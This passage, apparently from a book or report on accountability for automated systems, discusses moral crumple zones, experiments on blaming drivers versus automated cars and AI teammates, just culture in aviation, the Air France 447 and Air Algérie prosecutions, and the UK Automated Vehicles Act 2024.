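Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. By her account, when a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error message implying it had not, so the technician repeated the dose. The cause was a software fault. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake".

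Elish draws several features of moral crumple zones from the contrast between the Therac-25 overdoses and the accident at Three Mile Island. They are likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, whereas the overdoses came to public attention slowly, after months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of trouble except patients' complaints of pain, while the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong. The Therac-25 also did not do what its designers intended, whereas in her view the system at Three Mile Island performed as designed, and the failure lay in its design and maintenance.

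One counterexample cannot show which of these differences mattered, because they all occurred together. But the comparison suggests that having little control is not what attracts blame, since the technicians had less chance to prevent the harm than the operators at Three Mile Island did, and the press left them alone. Blame may fall on people who look as though they could have intervened, whether or not they could.

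### What the concept cannot decide

Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She thought these perceptions might enter the law through press coverage and accident reports, but she did not test this. She also chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often the pattern she describes occurs.

A harder problem is that her definition refers to *misattributed* responsibility, which assumes that somebody has already worked out who deserves the blame. An investigator still has to work that out using the control and knowledge conditions. In the Tempe crash, the operator seems to deserve blame for not watching the road. The term applies only to the part of the blame placed on her that belongs to Uber, and it provides no way to measure that part.

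The label "moral crumple zone" can fit almost anybody if it is used loosely. Elish suggested that it might apply to drivers who ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars, because the cars may have driven in ways that people did not expect, but she offered no evidence that they had. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to the operators at Chernobyl and to a nurse whose job is to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendations. The term fits the nurse if she has 20 seconds per patient and no access to their records, but she is at fault if she has the records, the training and plenty of time, and never looks.

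### Experiments on drivers and their cars

Experiments can test whether people blame the human more, since the researcher decides what each party did. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, wrote short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors, and either could be a human or a machine. In the most important version, the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve, so both were at fault. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in the first three studies they also rated how far each had caused the death.

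| Study | Participants compared | How the crash was presented | Extra points given to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Short story in which the car must hit one person or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

The human received more blame in all five studies, but the gap nearly vanished in the largest and most representative one. Awad and colleagues expected juries to be biased towards absolving manufacturers in such cases. Study 5 only weakly supports this expectation, because participants gave both the human and the machine more than 65 points on average.

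Their better evidence for Elish's idea is that participants blamed the machine less when a person was supervising it. In Study 2, an unsupervised self-driving car received 76 points of blame for failing to swerve. When a car made the same mistake and its human supervisor also missed it, the machine received 60.

When only the second driver erred, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed, participants mostly blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the first two studies, making the mistake raised blame by about 60 points, and being human made no reliable difference. People therefore did not blame a human for everything, but they blamed a human more readily when the human had also failed at something.

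These stories describe what the drivers did but not how hard it would have been to do better. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) addressed this omission in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They told 250 licensed drivers about Robyn, whose car had driven itself successfully for a long time before suddenly requiring her to take over. She failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, Robyn had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, reading the news, or letting her mind wander to dinner or a holiday.

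Participants recognised that a distracted Robyn was less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but this had no measurable effect on how responsible they held her. On a 100-point scale, they rated her about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer. They judged her much the same whether she had chosen the distraction or her mind had drifted. Many reasoned that she should have expected the automation to fail, or had accepted the duty by using the car.

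Blaming Robyn is reasonable in the podcast version, because she chose to look for one, but less so when her mind wandered, which she did not choose. Even when she paid full attention, participants held her only about 10 points less responsible than the distracted drivers, and still far more responsible than the car or the manufacturer. But nobody had told participants how badly people perform at this task, and most of them had rarely or never driven such a car.

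### Why other experiments point the other way

Several studies have found that people blame the machine more than the human. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports an experiment that gave 198 people stories in which either a human driver or an automated vehicle made a mistake and crashed, and a repeat with 317 others. Participants blamed the automated vehicle more for the same mistake, although the second experiment was inconclusive for simple situations. Participants did not expect machines to drive better than humans, so disappointment doesn't explain the extra blame. The paper suggests that people might hold machines to a higher standard anyway.

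This result is compatible with the earlier ones. Franklin and colleagues asked each participant to judge one kind of driver alone, so the story had no human supervisor who could take some of the machine's blame. People may judge a machine more harshly when it drives alone than when someone was supposed to be watching it.

Blame depends on the human's role as well as their presence. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied driving, medical and military cases in which a human and a machine acted independently and neither supervised the other. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed whoever broke a norm, and in the first two this effect was the same for humans and machines. This fits the suggestion that people are blamed when they have a duty to supervise. A research review in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving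 Conditions* (2026) reports that people hold humans less responsible as vehicles become more automated, partly because the humans seem less able to control them, though some responsibility remains.

A story can also influence whom readers blame by naming a cause. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes research in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by humans. Participants who read that the automation caused the crash have little reason to look for a human culprit, whereas those who read the double-error stories have to divide the blame themselves.

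A press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, describes research led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University on cars whose drivers must be ready to take over at any moment. People blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver, the opposite of what Beckers and colleagues found for a similar kind of car. Neither a missing supervisor nor a missing override can explain this difference. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than Elish's examples might suggest. A human supervisor can draw blame away from a machine when both fail, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and people sometimes still blame the machine more.

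### Where blame goes when a machine cannot bear it

A court cannot fine a machine, even when people blame it for harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how people reassign a machine's share of the fault when they have to give it to somebody else. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as leaking a manuscript or deleting a company's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

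About 36 percent of the jurors had blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, this juror assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell, even though the juror was reassigning blame for the company's own AI.

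Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim. Counting all 71 as misplaced blame assumes that the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share, which is debatable. If jurors had only scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion, the user and victim would also have gained a little. They gained more than that in 26 of 95 judgments. An experiment that lets people blame "the car" may therefore understate how much blame the human would receive in a real proceeding.

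People can also assume that a machine had no real choice. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member bank team to about 1,800 participants in total. The team had mishandled loans, and the description didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated a human who worked with an AI system 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, than one who worked with another human, even when they imagined themselves in the job. The explanation that best fitted the data was that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, so the human seemed to be the one who could have decided otherwise.

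By contrast, overseers in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues felt less responsible for the crash when the AI had left them only one possible action. However, they did not hold the system's developer, who would have designed that restriction, any more responsible than the other overseers did.

These participants were judging themselves and knew that the other buttons had been greyed out, which an outsider may not know. An overseer with one available action could technically still reject it, although people in that group did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. A log that records only "action approved by operator" would make the approval look like a free choice, so an investigator has to find out which options the screen offered at that moment.

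### Signs to look for

An investigator can suspect a moral crumple zone when early accounts name the last person who touched the system, and nobody has yet examined the system itself. Within days of the Tempe crash, a newspaper quoted the police chief as saying that Uber was probably not at fault and she would not rule out charges against the driver. The NTSB's preliminary account of the software failures came two months after the crash. An investigator can compare the date of an accusation with the date the technical evidence arrived to see whether the accuser could have considered it.

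Another sign is a statement that the machine "worked as designed". The investigator should ask what the design required the person to do, and whether anyone had tested ordinary people doing it. Old advertising and press coverage can show how the machine was promoted. A 1986 newspaper article quoted an expert who said the new Airbus A320 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". A manufacturer that sells a machine as a safeguard against human error has a weak argument if it later blames human error alone.

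The phrase "human error" is suspect for the same reason. Elish observes that it generally means the operator's error, although designers and managers are human too. In 1974, the aviation safety specialist Jerome Lederer objected that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted categories that would, such as pilot error caused by the aircraft's design.

Blame can also fall on the machine instead of a person. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) describes this as the mirror image of the moral crumple zone. An investigator who writes that an AI agent "decided" to delete the files, and names nobody who configured it or gave it access, assigns responsibility to something that cannot answer for it. The paper recommends that organisations be able to trace every output to a named person. That could create a new moral crumple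 zone if the person named is a junior employee who cannot change the system, so the investigator should check what that person controlled.

These signs show where an inquiry may have stopped too early, but they don't prove that the operator is innocent. Police may correctly blame a drunk driver within an hour of a crash, and the car may have worked perfectly. The clearest sign is an account that covers no decisions made before the day of the accident. An account of Three Mile Island that began at 4 a.m. that day would include the operators who shut off the pumps, but not the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the filters.

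## Handling accidents: investigation, just culture and prosecution

On 24 July 2014, an Air Algérie flight from Ouagadougou to Algiers stalled at 31,000 feet and crashed in northern Mali, killing all 116 people aboard. The Spanish airline Swiftair owned and flew the aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83. Investigators published their findings in 2016, and a Paris court convicted Swiftair of manslaughter ten years later. After an accident like this, somebody has to secure the evidence, keep the safety inquiry separate from discipline, classify what the crew did and decide whether to refer anyone for prosecution.

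### Securing the evidence

SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014* summarises what investigators learned from the flight data recorder. Soon after the aircraft levelled off, ice crystals probably blocked a pressure sensor at the front of the right engine, and then the one on the left. The false readings made the engines appear to produce more thrust than they did, so the autothrottle held the thrust below what level flight required. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude. According to the Aviation Safety Network's timeline, the aircraft began to descend five and a half minutes after it first lost speed.

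The crew had not switched on the engine anti-icing. They did not react when the control column shook or when the stall warning followed three seconds later. The autopilot stayed on for 25 seconds after the shaking began and kept commanding nose-up after the wings had stalled. When the crew took over, their control inputs were mainly nose-up, the opposite of what recovery requires. The nose dropped anyway, but the aircraft did not recover from the stall.

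The cockpit voice recorder yielded nothing useful because its erase mechanism was faulty. Investigators therefore could not tell whether the crew forgot the anti-icing or decided they did not need it. They also could not assess whether the crew's experience or conditions of employment had contributed.

After any accident with an automated system, the urgent job is to copy evidence that may soon disappear, including logs, video, the software version and its settings, and a record of what the screen showed and which options it offered. A remote update can replace the software that was running during the accident. Training records, rosters and earlier incident reports usually last longer, but they matter as much because they show what the organisation knew. Someone other than the manufacturer and the employer should hold a copy, since either may be held responsible for the accident.

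### Keeping the safety inquiry apart from discipline

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigations must be separate from judicial and disciplinary proceedings. A state may release cockpit recordings or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

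A pilot who expects her statement to reach a prosecutor may say very little, and then nobody learns which mode she thought the autopilot was in, because a recorder can show only the actual mode. An organisation outside aviation can copy part of aviation's arrangement by assigning different people to the inquiry and any disciplinary process, and by telling witnesses beforehand who will see their statements. It should not promise them secrecy that a court could override.

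Separating accident investigation from the assignment of blame does little to stop readers from finding blame in the report. When the Air Algérie findings came out, the Associated Press reported in one sentence that crew failures had likely caused the crash and that investigators were not assigning responsibility. Both statements were true, but the distinction would have meant little to the pilots' relatives.

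European aviation law also protects the people who report incidents. EU Regulation 376/2014 defines *just culture* as one in which front-line staff and others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are still not tolerated under this definition. Employers may not penalise staff because of what an incident report contains, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. States must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only through a report.

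The last protection is subject to national criminal law, so it may not stop a prosecutor after a fatal crash. Under the definition, the standard also depends on what the employer taught. If an airline never explained to its pilots that the autothrottle stops protecting the speed in HOLD mode, a pilot who did not know this has a good claim to protection.

### Reason's culpability test

The regulation does not explain how to tell an honest error from gross negligence. The psychologist James Reason offered a procedure in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An investigator puts these questions to each unsafe act separately:

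1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it was sabotage or something like it.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? A medical reason mitigates this.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may have been reckless. If it was not, the system induced the violation.
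4. Would a comparable peer have done the same in the circumstances, as they appeared at the time? If so, the error was blameless, although someone with a history of unsafe acts may need training or counselling.
5. If a peer would have done better, does poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference? If so, the system induced the error. If not, it may have been negligent.

Reason took the fourth question, the *substitution test*, from Neil Johnston. He suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same kind of mistake.

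The Air Algérie pilots died in the crash, so nobody could discipline them, but their case shows how the answers can differ within a single flight. Nothing in the official findings suggests sabotage or drugs, so the first two questions can be set aside.

The manual said that icing conditions could exist below 6°C in visible moisture, and investigators thought these conditions had been present. If the crew forgot to turn on the anti-icing system, the substitution test somewhat favours them, because two large airlines reported that some MD-80 crews left it off in moisture when they saw no ice, although "some crews" doesn't show how common this was. If the crew decided not to turn it on, the third question applies. Investigators found that the procedure was not adapted to this kind of blockage, so the violation looks system-induced.

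A comparable crew might well have missed the falling airspeed, even though watching airspeed is basic flying and the needle had been moving for minutes. This crew were avoiding a storm and having trouble reaching air traffic control, and investigators of earlier MD-80 incidents had found that crews missed similar signs.

The crew's failure to lower the nose in the stall is the hardest act to excuse, since pilots learn to do this early in their training. If most comparable crews would have lowered it, the investigator moves to the fifth question and looks at the training. Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, states that the captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check and that the crew lacked required refresher flights after a period of inactivity. If these gaps explain the crew's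 response, the test shifts responsibility from the pilots towards the airline.

Previous accidents are poor evidence for the substitution test. Crews who notice a stall and recover rarely get publicity, so a list of similar crashes cannot show how many pilots would have failed. Better evidence comes from putting ordinary crews into the same situation in a simulator without warning them, as Johnson and Pritchett did with the A320's descent modes. Passing the test clears the individual but not the organisation.

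If the operator in the Tempe crash was watching a show on her phone, her case would probably have stopped at the third question, because Uber's phone ban was clear and easy to obey.

### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker objects that no procedure of this kind can find the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, because people draw that line themselves. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that negligence is a label somebody applies to an act afterwards, knowing the outcome, so the important question is who has the authority to apply it.

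This objection applies to Reason's questions, because an investigator has to choose the peers for the substitution test and decide whether a procedure was "workable". An airline that runs the test on its own pilots has an interest in finding that their training was adequate. A prosecutor has no such interest but may not know what crews normally do.

Dekker is right that the outcome of a case can depend on who judges it. But some judgements aren't arbitrary, since people with very different interests would agree that a pilot who flew drunk was culpable. For less clear cases, an organisation can at least keep the managers who set the roster or bought the machine off the judging panel, include people who do the job, give written reasons and allow an appeal.

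A different reply is that victims are owed accountability. Just culture is an agreement between employers, staff and regulators, and the bereaved had no part in it. Future passengers benefit from the safety lessons, but the bereaved may lose the chance to see anyone held accountable for a death. A profession that judges its own members may also protect them. Dekker takes these concerns seriously, and in later work he favours a restorative approach, which begins by asking who was hurt, what they need and who has to meet that need.

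An honest public account may be most of what some families need, but some organisations will not give one. In allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report, the vice-president of a victims' association complained that Swiftair had tried to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing. Her association had worked for years just to obtain a trial. A criminal court can proceed without the responsible party's goodwill, but restoration depends on that party taking part.

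### Whether prosecution discourages reporting

Supporters of just culture often argue that prosecutions deter the incident reporting on which safety depends, and they repeatedly cite two examples. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol, in which an airliner abandoned its take-off because a towed aircraft was crossing the runway. Controllers' incident reports then fell by about half. In Denmark, a 2001 law gave people who reported incidents confidentiality and protection from punishment, and reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

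This evidence is thin because each example compares one organisation before and after a change, with no similar organisation for comparison. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot be attributed to immunity alone. Neither example shows what happened to accidents. People may plausibly report less when they fear prosecution, and a fall of half is hard to dismiss, but we cannot predict the effect of one more trial from these figures. They show even less about car drivers, most of whom have no incident-reporting system.

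Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. Air France crews reported the repeated sensor icing they met in 2008 and 2009, before the loss of Flight 447, but the airline did not give them the information they needed. The Paris Court of Appeal counted the poor handling of these reports among the airline's faults. Its list of those faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), states that Air France gave its pilots no effective operational response.

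### Prosecuting the person at the controls

Prosecutors in Los Angeles brought what appears to have been the first US felony case against a driver using a widely sold partial-automation system. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a motorway in Gardena with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Signs had warned drivers that the motorway was ending. Evidence at a preliminary hearing indicated that he had a hand on the wheel but that nobody had applied the brakes in the six minutes before the crash.

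Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence and received two years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

The case for blaming him is stronger than it would be for a driver whose car suddenly veers into a barrier. The end of a motorway and a red light are visible from a distance, and his car required him to watch the road. But the car checked for a hand on the wheel, so its monitoring gave him little reason to think he was doing anything wrong. His plea, like Vasquez's in Arizona, meant that no jury had to weigh these arguments.

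The law can punish errors that would go unpunished in a just culture. In January 2001, a trainee air traffic controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told the wrong Japan Airlines aircraft to descend. The instructor also missed the mistake, then gave a correction using the number of a flight that did not exist.

The aircraft's collision-avoidance computer issued an instruction to climb, but the captain obeyed the controller and kept descending. The two aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the violent manoeuvre that prevented a collision injured about 100 people.

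A Tokyo court acquitted the trainee and the instructor in 2006. An appeal court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2010. Most controllers could imagine mixing up two similar flight numbers, so the trainee would have a good chance of passing the substitution test. But the charge was professional negligence, which does not require gross negligence. The international rules at the time were also not clear enough about whether a pilot should obey the controller or the computer, and convicting two controllers could not fix that. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the controller and the other followed its computer, killing 71 people.

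Before referring a supervisor for prosecution, an organisation should therefore check which standard the law applies and what the supervisor could have known and done. Referral is easiest to defend when someone with real control knowingly committed a serious violation. A conviction may also have consequences beyond the sentence. *Audience filmée* (2026), from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for ordinary cases, announced a plenary hearing for 4 December 2026 on the civil liability of employees convicted over fatal accidents.

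### Air France 447: the same negligence, two verdicts

Prosecuting a company means proving a longer chain of events. After Air France 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009, the case against Airbus and Air France changed direction several times, as the dates published by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) show:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Investigating judges dismiss the case |
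| May 2021 | An appeal chamber sends both companies to trial |
| April 2023 | The trial court acquits them, and prosecutors appeal |
| May 2026 | The Court of Appeal convicts both of involuntary manslaughter |

Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court acquitted the companies despite finding some errors of "imprudence", because it found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. To convict, a court has to be satisfied that the negligence contributed to the deaths, and in this case the pilots' actions came between the companies' negligence and the deaths.

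On 21 May 2026, the Court of Appeal held that each company's faults had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way. It found four faults at Airbus:

- The aircraft's warning display gave the crew no message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It rated the sensor failure "major" when it should have been "hazardous".
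- It was slow to give airlines the information they needed to train and warn their crews.

Air France's two faults were inadequate training and its handling of the crews' reports.

It is fair to doubt the court's view that a clear message would have let the crew respond correctly, because this crew did not recognise a stall after 54 seconds of continuous warning. The court's argument about the severity rating is stronger. The court found that a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded, and the effect of grounding does not depend on how pilots react. That argument still requires a prediction about what the regulator would have done.

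Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The phrase is hard to reconcile with an indirect cause, which acts through other causes, here including the pilots' inputs. It makes more sense as a judgment about who should answer for the crash than as a complete account of its causes. The court expressly rejected the defence argument that only the pilots' faults had caused the accident.

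The BEA's investigation had concentrated on the crew. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a large difference between that account and the ruling, which set out a wider chain of causes. The two can both be right about the facts, because investigators asked what happened and how to prevent a repeat, while the court asked whether two companies had failed in their duties. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son and leads the victims' association, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. The French pilots' union, SNPL, also welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

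Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objects that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and what prosecutors argued at the first trial. No hearing or ruling on the appeals had been reported by early December 2026. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a successful appeal could lead to another full retrial.

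### Swiftair and the missing refresher flights

The Swiftair verdict came four months later, on 28 September 2026, after a three-week trial in March. The Paris criminal court found that negligence in training the crew had certainly contributed to the Air Algérie crash. Swiftair replied that it had followed the safety regulations and that the trial should never have taken place, because a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. ch-aviation's *Spain's Swiftair faces backlash from AH5017 crash victims* reports that the airline had repeatedly asked for the EU's Court of Justice to consider whether France could try it. Swiftair had ten days to appeal.

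The court addressed a question that the crash investigators had left open. The investigators listed contributory factors involving the aircraft's manuals, its late stall warnings and an autopilot that kept raising the nose, but they did not list Swiftair's training. Without a voice recording, they could not judge whether the crew's experience mattered.

Their recommendations also raise doubt about whether the crew's missed refresher training contributed to the accident. They wanted pilots to learn how an MD-80 stalls at cruising altitude, and simulators to reproduce the late warnings and the autopilot's failure to disconnect. If existing courses and simulators left this out, the refresher training might not have prepared the crew for it. The captain had about 10,000 hours on the type, so lack of experience with the aircraft does not explain his response. But recent practice in recognising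 and recovering from any stall could have helped, and the airline was responsible for providing it.

### Why companies are hard to convict, and what a fine can do

| Accident | Who faced charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2001 | Trainee controller and instructor | Convicted on appeal; suspended prison sentences |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Airbus and Air France | Acquitted, then convicted; €225,000 each; appeals announced |
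| Air Algérie 5017, 2014 | Swiftair | Convicted; €225,000 |
| Tempe, 2018 | Test-car operator, but not Uber | Guilty plea; three years' probation |
| Gardena, 2019 | Tesla driver, but not Tesla | No-contest plea; two years' probation |

These cases are too few and too different to show how often courts punish individuals rather than companies, but they do show why individuals are easier to prosecute. A prosecutor can point to a red light that a driver ran, whereas a decision about a warning display involves many people and takes effect years later, through someone else's mistake. The company can argue that the mistake would have happened anyway.

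Under French law since 2000, a person who indirectly causes a death is guilty of manslaughter only if they deliberately breached a specific safety duty or committed a particularly serious fault. A company can be guilty through ordinary negligence, so a court can convict the organisation without finding that any one engineer or manager was grossly careless. The court must still be certain that the negligence contributed to the death.

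The €225,000 fines were the maximum, because French law caps a company's fine for this offence at five times an individual's. Airbus (2026) reported revenue of €33.2 billion for the first half of the year, so it takes in €225,000 in less than two minutes. Together, the two fines for Air France 447 come to about €1,970 for each person killed. Air France paid relatives €17,500 per victim in 2009, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

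A fine of €225,000 can hardly deter anyone by itself. Suppose an airline could save €1 million by skipping a training course, but doing so would raise the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 1,000. Even if conviction after a crash were certain, the fine would add only €225 to the expected cost of skipping the course. Compensation, the lost aircraft and damage to the airline's reputation would add far more.

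The conviction matters more than the money because it puts the company's decisions on the public record. Families in the Air France case said that corporate reputations were at stake. A conviction can also correct an account that considered only the pilots' part in the accident, but it does not change the aircraft's design. In 2016, the Air Algérie investigators asked for studies of permanent anti-icing for the engine sensors and of an autopilot that disconnects when a stall approaches. Swiftair could have trained its crews better, but those design changes were up to the manufacturer and the regulators, who were not on trial.

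## Writing traffic law that puts responsibility where control is

After a crash, a court can only enforce duties that the law already imposed. Most traffic law gives nearly all of these duties to the driver, because one person used to do all the driving. When the car does some of it, lawmakers must decide who counts as the driver, when responsibility passes between person and machine, what duties the person keeps while the car is driving, who has to prove what happened, and who pays the victim. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers all but the last of these in unusual detail, and an older British law covers payment to victims.

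### Who counts as the driver

The Act's special rules apply only to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, creates a legal role called the *user-in-charge*. Under section 46, a person in the driver's seat has this role if the car has an authorised feature of the right kind, the feature is engaged, and the person is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. Being in that position means little more than being able to reach the wheel and pedals, so the user-in-charge may still have no chance of changing the outcome.

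Other authorised cars will need no user-in-charge and can travel empty. A licensed operator must oversee their journeys and, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, detect and respond to problems. Under section 53, using a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment if somebody dies.

### What the user-in-charge is excused from

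Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from any offence that arises from the way the car is driven. If the car speeds or cuts across a cyclist, a court cannot convict her of speeding or dangerous driving.

The immunity can survive a late takeover. Suppose the car drifts across the centre line, and the person behind the wheel grabs it half a second before the car hits an oncoming van. She was driving at the moment of impact, but the crash resulted from what the car did earlier, so she keeps her immunity unless her own driving in that half-second also contributed and fell below the standard expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system disengaged 0.02 seconds before impact because the operator had steered. A law based only on who was driving at the moment of impact would have treated that as an ordinary human-driven crash.

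For other purposes, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. She still needs a licence and must be sober, because the immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications. She also commits an offence under section 54 if she engages the feature when it would have been obvious to a careful user that the car's condition made it dangerous. She remains responsible for tolls, for where she leaves the car parked, and for the driving if she has tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

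Most of these duties concern things she can decide or check, but a few are harder to justify that way. Read literally, the law may still forbid her to hold a phone, even though the car needs nobody to watch the road. Section 50 lets ministers adjust such rules by regulation. If she climbs into the back seat, she keeps a driver's duties until someone else takes over or the feature disengages. She also appears to lose her immunity, which depends on her being in a position to take control.

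### A crash before, during and after the transition period

Under the Act, a car's *transition demand* gives the user-in-charge a set time, the *transition period*, to take control. Section 7 requires the government to set rules for cars that issue these demands. As far as is reasonably practicable, the rules must ensure that the period is long enough for her to prepare and take over, and that the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime. When the period ends, the car must alert her again and, if she has not responded, deal safely with the situation.

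Under section 48, her immunity ends when the period ends. Suppose the car is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour and she is reading a report when it issues a demand at 3:00:00 p.m. because of roadworks ahead. The Act does not fix the length of the period, so assume it is ten seconds, in which the car covers about 300 metres.

| Time of crash | What happened | Could a court convict her over the driving? |
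|---|---|---|
| 2:59:55 | The car left its lane and hit a motorcyclist | No, because there had been no demand |
| 3:00:06 | The car hit a van while she was putting the report away | No, because the period was still running |
| 3:00:08 | She took the wheel at 3:00:07, too late to correct a swerve the car had begun | No, unless her own poor driving also contributed |
| 3:00:20 | She never responded. The car stopped in its lane, as its authorisation required, and a lorry ran into it | Possibly, because her immunity ended at 3:00:10 |
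| 3:00:14 | She never responded. The car kept its speed and hit the queue at the roadworks | No, if the car breached the requirement to deal safely with her silence |

In the lorry case, section 49 stops the court from treating the car's manoeuvre as the act of the woman in the driver's seat. Prosecutors would have to rely on her own conduct, which was sitting there and not responding to a demand to drive. She might be to blame if she had taken a sleeping pill, but not if she had suffered a stroke.

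The provision in the last row is the best drafted in the Act. Without it, a car could demand that a sleeping person take over, wait ten seconds, and leave that person answerable for a crash at full speed. The provision keeps the company responsible for how the car behaves when nobody takes over, though the user-in-charge can still be held responsible for ignoring the demand.

Eriksson and Stanton found that some people need more than ten seconds to take over, so a small mismatch remains. A user-in-charge who needs 14 seconds would lose her immunity four seconds before she had control, unless the car failed in its own duty during that time.

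### Who has to prove it

Section 51 requires a person who claims the immunity to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not run out. In English criminal law, a defendant normally proves something by showing that it is more likely than not to be true. If the period had run out but she argues that the car then failed to cope, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

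The heavier burden covers facts that she is badly placed to prove. Whether the crash happened at 3:00:08 or 3:00:12 can decide the case, and the best evidence is in logs that the company controls or knows how to read. If the log is missing, she could lose an immunity she was entitled to. A better rule would presume in her favour whenever the car fails to produce a usable record, because the company, unlike her, can build a reliable recorder.

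One provision does protect a user who could not reasonably be expected to know that the government had withdrawn her car's authorisation. The law treats her as if the authorisation still applied.

### Who answers in the driver's place, and who pays

Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. According to CMS, this company must be of good repute and financial standing and able to meet its obligations, and a public register will list it.

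If a car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can order the authorised company to fix the problem or put right the harm, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A court does not convict the company of speeding in the driver's place, and the company's own criminal offences mainly concern false or withheld safety information. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, could therefore mislead when it describes the company as "primarily responsible for the offences".

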